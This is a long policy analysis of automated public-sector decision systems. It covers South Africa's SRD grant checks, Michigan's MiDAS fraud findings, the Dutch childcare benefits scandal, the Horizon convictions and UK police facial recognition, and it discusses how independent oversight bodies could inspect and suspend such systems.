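Nobody has reliably measured how many people the checks wrongly excluded. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the drop in recipients to the digital process, but the government also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350 that April. The campaigners cited a 2021 estimate that the system rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. That estimate is based on the age of the unemployment data. The judge recorded it but did not adopt it.

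The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, counsel for the social development department argued that replacing the automated process with a human one would cause "administrative paralysis", since about 15 million people are on the system. He accepted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the records corrected.

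The appeal figures cast doubt on that answer. Roberts (2026) reported in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that, according to the campaigners' counsel, people lodge a million appeals a month and 99% fail. Many of those people may be ineligible, so the rate alone does not prove that the system is broken. But the department's counsel explained that applicants must first get the faulty database corrected, and the tribunal then checks the databases again. An appeal that repeats the original check will mostly repeat its errors. The department could find out how often this happens by having officials fully investigate a random sample of failed appeals.

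The government's argument about scale supports keeping automated checks more than it supports refusing applications in person. The campaigners want offices to help the minority who cannot apply online, while everyone else continues as before. The government has introduced self-help kiosks, but the campaigners' counsel said only some offices had them.

According to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026), the appeal court had still not given judgment on 25 November 2026. About 8 million people receive the SRD grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. In South Africa an appeal ordinarily suspends a court order, so people who the High Court thought were entitled to better treatment have waited nearly two years for it.

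### Payment during the dispute, and Michigan's fraud system

An appeal that takes three months is little help to someone who cannot pay this month's rent. Suppose the invented agency pays each person £100 a week and takes six weeks to resolve each flag. Continuing to pay all 5,000 flagged people would cost £3 million, of which £2.4 million would go to the 4,000 who were entitled to it. At most £600,000 would go to people who were not, and the agency could recover some of that later. Stopping every payment would protect that £600,000 but withhold four times as much from people who had done nothing wrong.

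The balance would change if most flags were correct or if fraudsters usually disappeared with the money. The agency could then hold back only the disputed part of a payment, or decide urgent cases within days. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits, because they may have nothing else to live on. Six years later, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because those benefits do not depend on financial need.

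In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the figures differed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that people no longer checked after finding work. If the person did not reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. Like Robodebt, MiDAS sometimes created false discrepancies by spreading earnings evenly over a longer period.

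A person found guilty had to repay the benefit, plus a penalty of four times that amount and 12% interest. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 therefore owed $10,000 before interest. The state collected the money by taking wages and tax refunds, and some people learned of the accusation only then.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, and a federal lawsuit pressed it to review the old ones. Its first batch covered 22,427 automated findings, of which 93% were wrong. The full review gave these results:

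| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was roughly half as high when humans were involved, though those cases may have differed in other ways. Even then, almost half of the fraud accusations were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong.

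The US and Michigan constitutions both forbid the state to take property without due process, which normally means fair notice and a chance to respond first. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed claimants to sue individual officials for denying them due process. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court held that people could also seek damages from the state for violating its own constitution. Neither court held a trial on what had happened to each person, but the second ruling meant Michigan could have to compensate people for losses beyond the money it had taken. Three months later the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. It had refunded about $21 million by 2017, but a refund does not compensate someone who lost a home or went bankrupt while the state was still claiming the debt.

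### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards childcare in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent the highest-scoring applications to officials. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials did not see why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the administration €2.75 million.

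The model helped officials decide whom to examine, and other families came under suspicion because investigators targeted a whole childminding agency. In either case, officials could demand the full year's allowance back over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. A parent who received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of her own share could owe the entire €10,000. If officials also labelled her grossly negligent, they could refuse her an affordable repayment plan. Families lost homes, jobs and relationships, and many fell deeply into debt. The model did not set the penalties, so making it fairer would have spread them more evenly without making them less harsh.

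Many parents appealed, but they often could not find out what they had done wrong, and some who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed a proportionate reduction. For years, even a well-informed parent with a good lawyer could lose, because the judges accepted a bad rule and an appeal could correct only departures from it.

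A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. It promised every recognised victim at least €30,000, without first calculating their exact losses, and later took over many of their debts and added payments for their children. By 2025 about 69,000 people had applied, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

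The flat payment got money to people faster than individual claims would have, but it attracted many applicants who did not qualify, whose claims the administration still had to examine. Parents who had lost more than the flat payment had to prove their losses in a further procedure, and many waited years. They needed records from the administration that had wronged them, so poor record-keeping delayed compensation as well as appeals.

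### Horizon and computer evidence

An official or judge may also trust the computer more than the person. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, after an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon could make it show shortfalls that did not exist.

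Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this requirement burdensome and largely useless, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then applied a common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

The presumption that a computer was working correctly makes sense for a simple device whose faults are obvious, but a large program can work in thousands of post office branches and fail in one without any visible sign. The defendant must produce evidence of a fault, but the prosecutor and its supplier hold that evidence. Before Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her lawyers repeatedly asked for more records from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, but did not get everything they needed. She went to prison while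 pregnant, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

The barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed in 2020 that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known errors, security checks and records of changes. This would be more useful than a certificate that the system worked, and take less work than proving every program free of faults. Between January and April 2025 the Ministry of Justice took evidence on changing the presumption that computers work correctly, though this did not itself change the law. It suggested that any change should cover evidence generated by software, such as an accounting balance, but not ordinary digital records such as photographs and text messages.

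The presumption comes from criminal trials, but a benefits claimant faces a similar problem if a tribunal accepts the agency's printout as proof. The agency should have to produce the full record of the decision before it asks her to explain what the software did wrong.

### Errors that nobody appeals

Suppose the invented agency stops payments to all 5,000 people it flags. If 10% of the 4,000 wrongly flagged people appeal and all win, the agency corrects 400 decisions and 3,600 errors stand. If half of the 4,000 appealed and won, 2,000 errors would still stand. People fail to appeal because they do not understand the letter, miss the deadline, fear making things worse or assume the computer is right.

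A low number of successful appeals can also make a bad system look good. Appeals overturned 400 of the agency's 5,000 flags, so it could truthfully report that only 8% were overturned, even though 80% were wrong.

One successful appeal can help many people if the agency looks for the cause. The claimant's case shows that version 9 of the data-preparation program drops the account type. Suppose 600 of the 4,000 wrong flags have the same cause. The agency can use its log to find the people affected, restore their payments, and explain why in writing, whether or not they complained. It should also repay late fees that the delay caused and correct any suspicion of fraud it has passed to other agencies. The other 3,400 wrong flags have different causes, so the agency still needs audits to find them.

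| Remedy | Who benefits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | People who understand the decision and persist | Others with the same error get nothing |
| Reopening every similar case | Everyone whom the agency can find in its records | It needs good logs and works only for faults that someone has identified |
| Compensation scheme | People who apply | Strict proof is slow, while light proof attracts people who suffered no loss |
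| Group lawsuit | Members of the group | It can take years, as Robodebt's did, and may settle for less than people lost |
| Legislation | Everyone whom the law covers | It replaces individual judgement and may include people who do not deserve it |

By early 2024 the courts had quashed only about 100 Horizon convictions, and some people were too distrustful or exhausted to appeal. An Act of May 2024 then quashed the relevant convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once, and Scotland passed its own law. The government accepted that this might clear a few guilty people. That risk is acceptable when convictions rest on unreliable evidence, but it would be dangerous for parliaments to overturn court judgments routinely. A benefits agency rarely needs such a law, because it can usually correct its own decisions.

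When an agency finds a fault that affects a group of people, it should normally reopen their cases rather than wait for them to appeal. This costs more at first, and the agency will sometimes discover that it underpaid people who never knew it. That expense is part of the cost of automation, since the software that repeats an error thousands of times also makes the affected cases easier to find.

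People under secret surveillance can rarely start any of these processes. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. The US Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the challengers could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or certainly would. Prosecutors must notify defendants when they use evidence from this surveillance, but they first did so only in October 2013, five years after the law passed. If an agency reads someone's messages and that person is never prosecuted, they will probably never find out.

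If software flags a benefits claim for checking and the payment arrives late, a claimant who isn't told about the flag has no reason to suspect the software. Telling her once the check is over would seldom endanger an investigation.

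## Independent bodies with power to inspect and stop systems

An oversight body is an institution outside an agency with legal power to inspect the agency's work. Its inspectors can look for faults in an automated system without waiting for a complaint, which matters because claimants who never learn that the system flagged them cannot complain about it. Audit offices, data protection authorities, ombudsmen and courts all do some of this work, but few can both examine a system thoroughly and stop it.

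### The powers an inspector needs

An inspector first has to find out that a system exists. Public registers omit some systems, so agencies should have to notify the oversight body of every one, including those too sensitive to publish. The body should also be able to search contracts and software accounts for systems an agency forgot to report.

Inspectors need to be able to enter offices, watch staff at work and copy records. An agency that chooses which documents to hand over can leave out damaging ones without lying. Inspectors need copies because the agency may retrain the model or delete the data before they return. Documents describe how the designers intended the system to work, so inspectors must also be able to run the current version on real cases.

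Suppliers hold some of the evidence an inspector needs. When South Wales Police began using live facial recognition, the manufacturer kept the details of the training data confidential, so the force could not check how well the data represented different groups. An inspector who could question only the police could not have checked this either.

The oversight body should decide what to publish, with narrow exceptions for personal data and real secrets. An agency that can veto reports about itself is most likely to block the findings the public most needs.

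A power to suspend systems requires more care, because switching off a benefits system could leave everyone unpaid. The body should be able to order narrower measures, such as paying flagged claimants while officials review their cases, returning to an earlier version of the model or selecting cases at random. It should be able to issue orders that take effect immediately and last a few weeks, and the agency should be able to challenge them in court.

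A government can also weaken a watchdog without repealing any of its powers, as happened when the US surveillance board lost its quorum. Britain left the post of biometrics commissioner vacant for just under a year before William Webster took over in November 2025, and the related surveillance camera post was empty for longer, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Fixed terms, a deadline for filling vacancies and a budget set by parliament make this harder.

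### Who has which powers

The table gives typical powers, which vary between countries.

| Body | What it can inspect | Can it test on real data? | Can it compel suppliers? | Can it stop a system? | How secure is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State audit office | Most government records, on its own initiative | Usually | Often, for records of public spending | No | Usually strong, with a long fixed term |
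| Data protection authority | Systems that use personal data | Yes | Yes, if they handle the data | Yes, by banning the use of the data | EU law protects its independence, but its budget can be tight |
| Ombudsman | Case files, usually after a complaint | Rarely | Sometimes | No | Usually reports to parliament |
| US inspector general | The agency's records and systems | Yes | Can demand documents | No | The president can dismiss them |
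| Parliament | What ministers and witnesses provide | No | Committees can summon them | Yes, by passing a law or refusing money | A government majority may protect ministers |
| Court | Evidence relevant to the case | Through experts | Yes, if the case requires it | Yes, if its use is unlawful | Strong, but someone has to sue |
| EU AI Act authority | Documents and data for high-risk systems, and sometimes code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the country |

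All of these bodies can usually publish their findings, but none automatically receives a complete list of the systems a government uses. Audit offices and inspectors general have some of the widest access but cannot order a system stopped. A court can stop an unlawful system but examines only what the parties bring to it.

Data protection authorities come closest to having the power both to inspect systems and to stop them. Britain's ICO (2026) lists complaints, enforcement notices and financial penalties among its tools. But a system can handle personal data properly and still apply the wrong benefit rule, and a data protection authority is not the obvious body to detect that error.

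Security of office matters greatly for independent inspectors. In January 2025, for example, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

State auditors were among the first outsiders to examine government algorithms. France's audit court reported in 2017 on the system that allocated university places. In 2020 Sweden's audit office found that automated decisions were efficient but the controls on them were inadequate. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, concluded that such audits were still largely ad hoc.

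The Netherlands Court of Audit made the work more systematic. In January 2021 it published a set of criteria that any agency could use to check itself. They covered:

- governance, including who is responsible for the system
- the model and its data, including checks for bias
- privacy
- general computer security, such as who can change the software

All four included ethical questions. In May 2022 the court reported on nine algorithms it had tested against these criteria. Three met all the basic requirements and six did not. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where and when crime was likely. The office that handles identity data could not verify for itself whether its software assessed passport photographs correctly. That office and the justice ministry's migration directorate had both outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what.

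These are mostly failures of management, and an auditor can find them without reading any code, so an audit office with few data scientists can use the method. But an agency can pass because it has clear responsibilities, good security and a bias test on file, while its system still makes too many mistakes.

The sample was small and deliberately chosen, so it does not show that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are deficient. In a wider survey that the court published in October 2024, 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the public register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. In December 2023, the American audit office had similarly reported that most of the federal agencies it examined had incomplete or inaccurate lists of their AI.

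The Dutch register has more than 1,000 entries, so auditing all of them at nine a year would take over a century. An audit office should therefore concentrate on systems that can stop payments or trigger investigations, and pick some others at random so that no agency can assume its systems won't be audited. It should also re-audit the systems that failed, since the Dutch court can only recommend changes.

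### The AI Act's national authorities

The EU's AI Act gives national authorities stronger powers than an audit office has. They can obtain a high-risk system's documentation and training data. They can also demand its source code if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. If a system presents a risk and its operator does not correct the problem, the authorities can restrict the system or take it off the market. For police, migration and border systems, the authority must normally be a data protection authority or a body with equivalent independence.

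As passed in 2024, the Act also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, ask for documents. If the documents are not enough to show whether someone's rights have been breached, these bodies can ask the national authority to organise a test, so they do not need their own testing facilities.

Each country had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, but many missed the deadline. Spain created a dedicated AI agency, while Ireland named 15 existing regulators and planned a central office to coordinate them. It is too early to compare their results because the duties on most high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. Until then, an authority may have few rules to enforce against a benefits office. Each country also decides in its own law whether public bodies can be fined.

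### Facial recognition and the Bridges judgment

Britain's plans for police facial recognition show how a country might build an oversight body almost from scratch. Live facial recognition scans the faces of people passing a camera and compares them with a watchlist. Police in England and Wales have used it without a statute written specifically for it.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after its facial recognition cameras operated near him in a Cardiff shopping street and at a protest. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found the force's use of the technology unlawful. Tomlinson (2020) explains in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales* that this use was not "in accordance with law", and that the force had carried out an inadequate data protection assessment and breached its equality duty.

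The first problem was that the force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. On equality, the court found that the police had not done enough to check whether the software was biased, though it did not find that it was. The supplier's secrecy did not excuse this failure. The court rejected Bridges' argument that the use was disproportionate, so the police could continue once they had better rules.

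National police guidance and new force policies followed, and in 2026 the High Court heard a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, was walking near London Bridge in February 2024 when the system matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the policy still gave officers too much choice.

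They lost on 21 April 2026. The policy, adopted after Thompson was stopped, allows cameras in crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person is likely to be. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), these limits and the need for senior approval were enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The police find crime hotspots by dividing London into hexagons and scoring each on three years of crime data. Hexagons that score in the top quarter of their police area qualify.

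The court left much unexamined. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that the claimants did not ask it to decide whether the technology was necessary and only faintly raised the equality duty. The court accepted that police may have used the same watchlist at two locations, but treated this as a question of how officers applied the policy, which was outside the case. It also declined to consider permanent cameras. Thompson said he intended to appeal.

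The judges had to answer the claim before them, so none of this is a criticism of them. An inspector with a right to see the watchlists could have asked, before anyone was stopped, why two of them were the same size.

### What the Home Office has proposed

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office, the interior ministry, announced a new legal framework in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*. The announcement followed a ten-week consultation that drew 1,261 responses online and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The government plans to include the changes in a Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet introduced when the commissioner responded on 17 November.

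| Question | Position now | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What law applies? | General police powers, with human rights, equality and data protection law | A statute with specific powers and duties, and a statutory code of practice |
| When can police use it? | Force policies decide, such as the Met's three situations | Use must be "intelligence led and proportionate" |
| Who approves it? | Senior officers, under force policy | Not settled in the announcement |
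| Who checks for bias? | Forces, under the equality duty, and tests that the Home Office commissions | Rigorous independent testing becomes a requirement |
| Who oversees it? | Several bodies, including the ICO and the biometrics commissioner | One new body takes over and expands some existing roles |
| Who can stop it? | A court, or the ICO on data protection grounds | The new body can also seek a court injunction in extreme cases |

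Nothing in the right-hand column is law yet.

The largest gap is in how uses are approved. In December 2025, *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* asked whether some uses should need more senior authorisation or independent oversight. Under the test in the November announcement, officers instead decide whether they believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". That is true of almost any busy street in a large city. The Met's existing rule for deployments based on specific intelligence is stricter, requiring that the person is likely to be there.

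*New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, by the campaign group Liberty, calls for independent authorisation of the most intrusive uses. *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026), by the university research project PROBabLE Futures, proposes making specified uses an offence unless police meet the legal requirements, as Britain's surveillance law already does for interception. An independent approver could not sensibly review every van deployment. It could approve the watchlist rules, each new use and any permanent camera, and leave individual deployments to senior officers, who would have to record their reasons.

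The new watchdog could seek an injunction, but this would be slow because it would have to persuade a judge, and the government expects it to do so only in extreme cases. These limits protect the police from a regulator's mistake, but they would work poorly if a software fault were causing wrongful stops every day. For such faults, the watchdog would need its own power to suspend a system briefly.

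Webster, the existing Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He had seen police forces use the technology in different ways and thought national standards could help. He also asked which safeguards would be in the statute and which in the code, how anyone would measure necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether each technology worked, and whether the new body would have enough money. The first question matters most, because ministers can usually change a code more easily than Parliament can change an Act.

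The framework would cover public bodies other than the police when they use biometrics for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted it to include local councils, the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions, and to cover tools that profile people as well as those that identify them. Based on the published description, the framework would probably not cover a model that scores benefit claims without biometric data.

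### Expansion before the law

Meanwhile, police use of facial recognition is growing. The Home Office is spending £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans, although plans announced in January were to increase it from 10 to 50, according to GB News' *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*. In June the Met was preparing to use the technology in the West End and Soho, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). By October the Home Office had published a policy for using it in administrative immigration enforcement. The3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in immigration records could lead to people being wrongly flagged, according to the Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026).

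The government cites results to justify continuing to use the cameras. Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and the Met reported 10.5% less crime in the area than a year earlier. The arrests are substantial evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime, since the Home Office gave no figures for similar areas without cameras. At the Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaching their conditions. Those figures show how often a correct match led to an arrest, but an inspector would also want to know how many people the system matched wrongly.

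Bias is the strongest reason not to wait. A committee chair's letter, published by UK Parliament, relays Liberty's point that police software was, at certain settings, 100 times more likely to falsely match Asian faces than white ones. techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use* cites laboratory tests that found no statistically significant differences at current police settings. Both can be true because changing the match threshold changes the errors. An independent body should therefore check which settings each force uses. The Home Office says it has tested a more accurate algorithm for searching stored images, but forces cannot adopt it until 2027.

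Scotland's government, by contrast, intends to make sure the use of facial recognition is lawful before police deploy it, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). During the wait, police may miss dangerous people they could have caught with the technology. But a new regulator will find it harder to refuse a system once forces have bought the vans and trained the staff.

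### Does Parliament look closely enough?

The slow progress on facial recognition supports a broader complaint in *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) that automated government in Britain escapes scrutiny at each stage. Programmers and suppliers make legal choices during design, often without a lawyer. The code then takes effect without the parliamentary approval that a new law would need. If someone later sues, judges may defer to the government without examining the system or its data. This lack of scrutiny is harmful because nobody knows whether the government is breaking the law.

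They found that the developers of at least 29 of 55 known government systems were undisclosed or unknown. One system, which selects immigration cases for officers to act on, uses nationality, age and another protected characteristic that the government blacked out when it released the documents.

The comparison between code and legislation is only partly fair. Parliament has never approved the manuals that tell caseworkers how to apply a statute, and members could not usefully debate thousands of lines of code. But a lawyer can read a manual more easily than code, and officials can depart from a manual in an unusual case, while code is applied automatically.

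Parliament also does more than the argument suggests, since pressure from members and the National Audit Office helped get the benefits department's fairness analysis published. But it often lacks a way to make ministers act. While Yvette Cooper was home secretary, a parliamentary committee questioned the legality of plans to install cameras in Croydon. Computer Weekly reported that she agreed a new framework was needed, but the cameras were installed without one.

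One of the two remedies Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose is a compulsory impact assessment during design or before purchase. The timing is right, because an agency can still turn down a supplier at that stage. But Canada already requires assessments, and there is little evidence that they stop bad projects. The proposal would work better if agencies had to send each assessment to an oversight body that could object publicly. The oversight body would also learn that the system existed.

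Their other remedy would bring audits of algorithms into court through the duty of candour, which requires a public authority facing judicial review to disclose the relevant facts fully. This would have helped in a case like Bridges, where much depended on what the police had failed to check. It would have done little for Thompson, because the High Court refused to admit expert reports on the reach and effectiveness of facial recognition, finding that they did not help to decide whether the policy was lawful. An audit can influence a judge only if the system's accuracy or fairness is a legal issue in the claim. The remedy also depends on a claimant who knows about the system and can afford to sue, so it would work better as a supplement to inspection than as a replacement.

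### One regulator or several?

The best argument for a single specialist regulator is that few people can test a complex model, and governments compete with technology companies to hire them. One regulator with ten data scientists could do more than ten regulators with one each. A single body would also have no reason to assume that another was dealing with the problem. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Home Office consultation 2025* supports merging the biometrics and forensic science regulators for England and Wales. It says Scotland's arrangement, which has a statutory code and a commissioner who investigates complaints, works "exceptionally well", but the commissioner is judging his own office.

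Existing regulators have knowledge that a new AI regulator would take years to acquire. A wrong benefit decision may come from a misread statute, bad data or unequal treatment, and the people who best understand each of these faults work in different institutions. Existing regulators also already have legal powers and court rulings to rely on. A new regulator would face disputes over what counts as AI, such as when Canada's immigration department argued that its Chinook software did not.

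Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the organisations it regulates, threatens both models. A specialist would deal with the same agencies and suppliers every week and might recruit from them. In Britain, the department creating the new watchdog is also paying for the vans. In an earlier submission, *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation*, Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked for a body with statutory powers that reports directly to Parliament as well as to ministers. Several regulators are harder to capture at once, but an agency may exploit the gaps between them or have to answer the same questions from each.

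Inspections can cost far less than the failures they are meant to prevent. Deloitte's review of Amsterdam's welfare model cost €35,000. Reviewing 1,000 systems at that price would cost €35 million, and most systems would not need a review. Full audits would cost more, but a single failure on the scale of Robodebt can cost billions.

A specialist body is the better choice for police facial recognition, because the technology is distinctive and oversight is now split between several small offices. For benefits, visas and tax, it is better to keep the existing regulators and give them a shared team of technical inspectors. One regulator should take the lead on each system. It should be required to answer referrals from the others and be able to suspend the system while it investigates.
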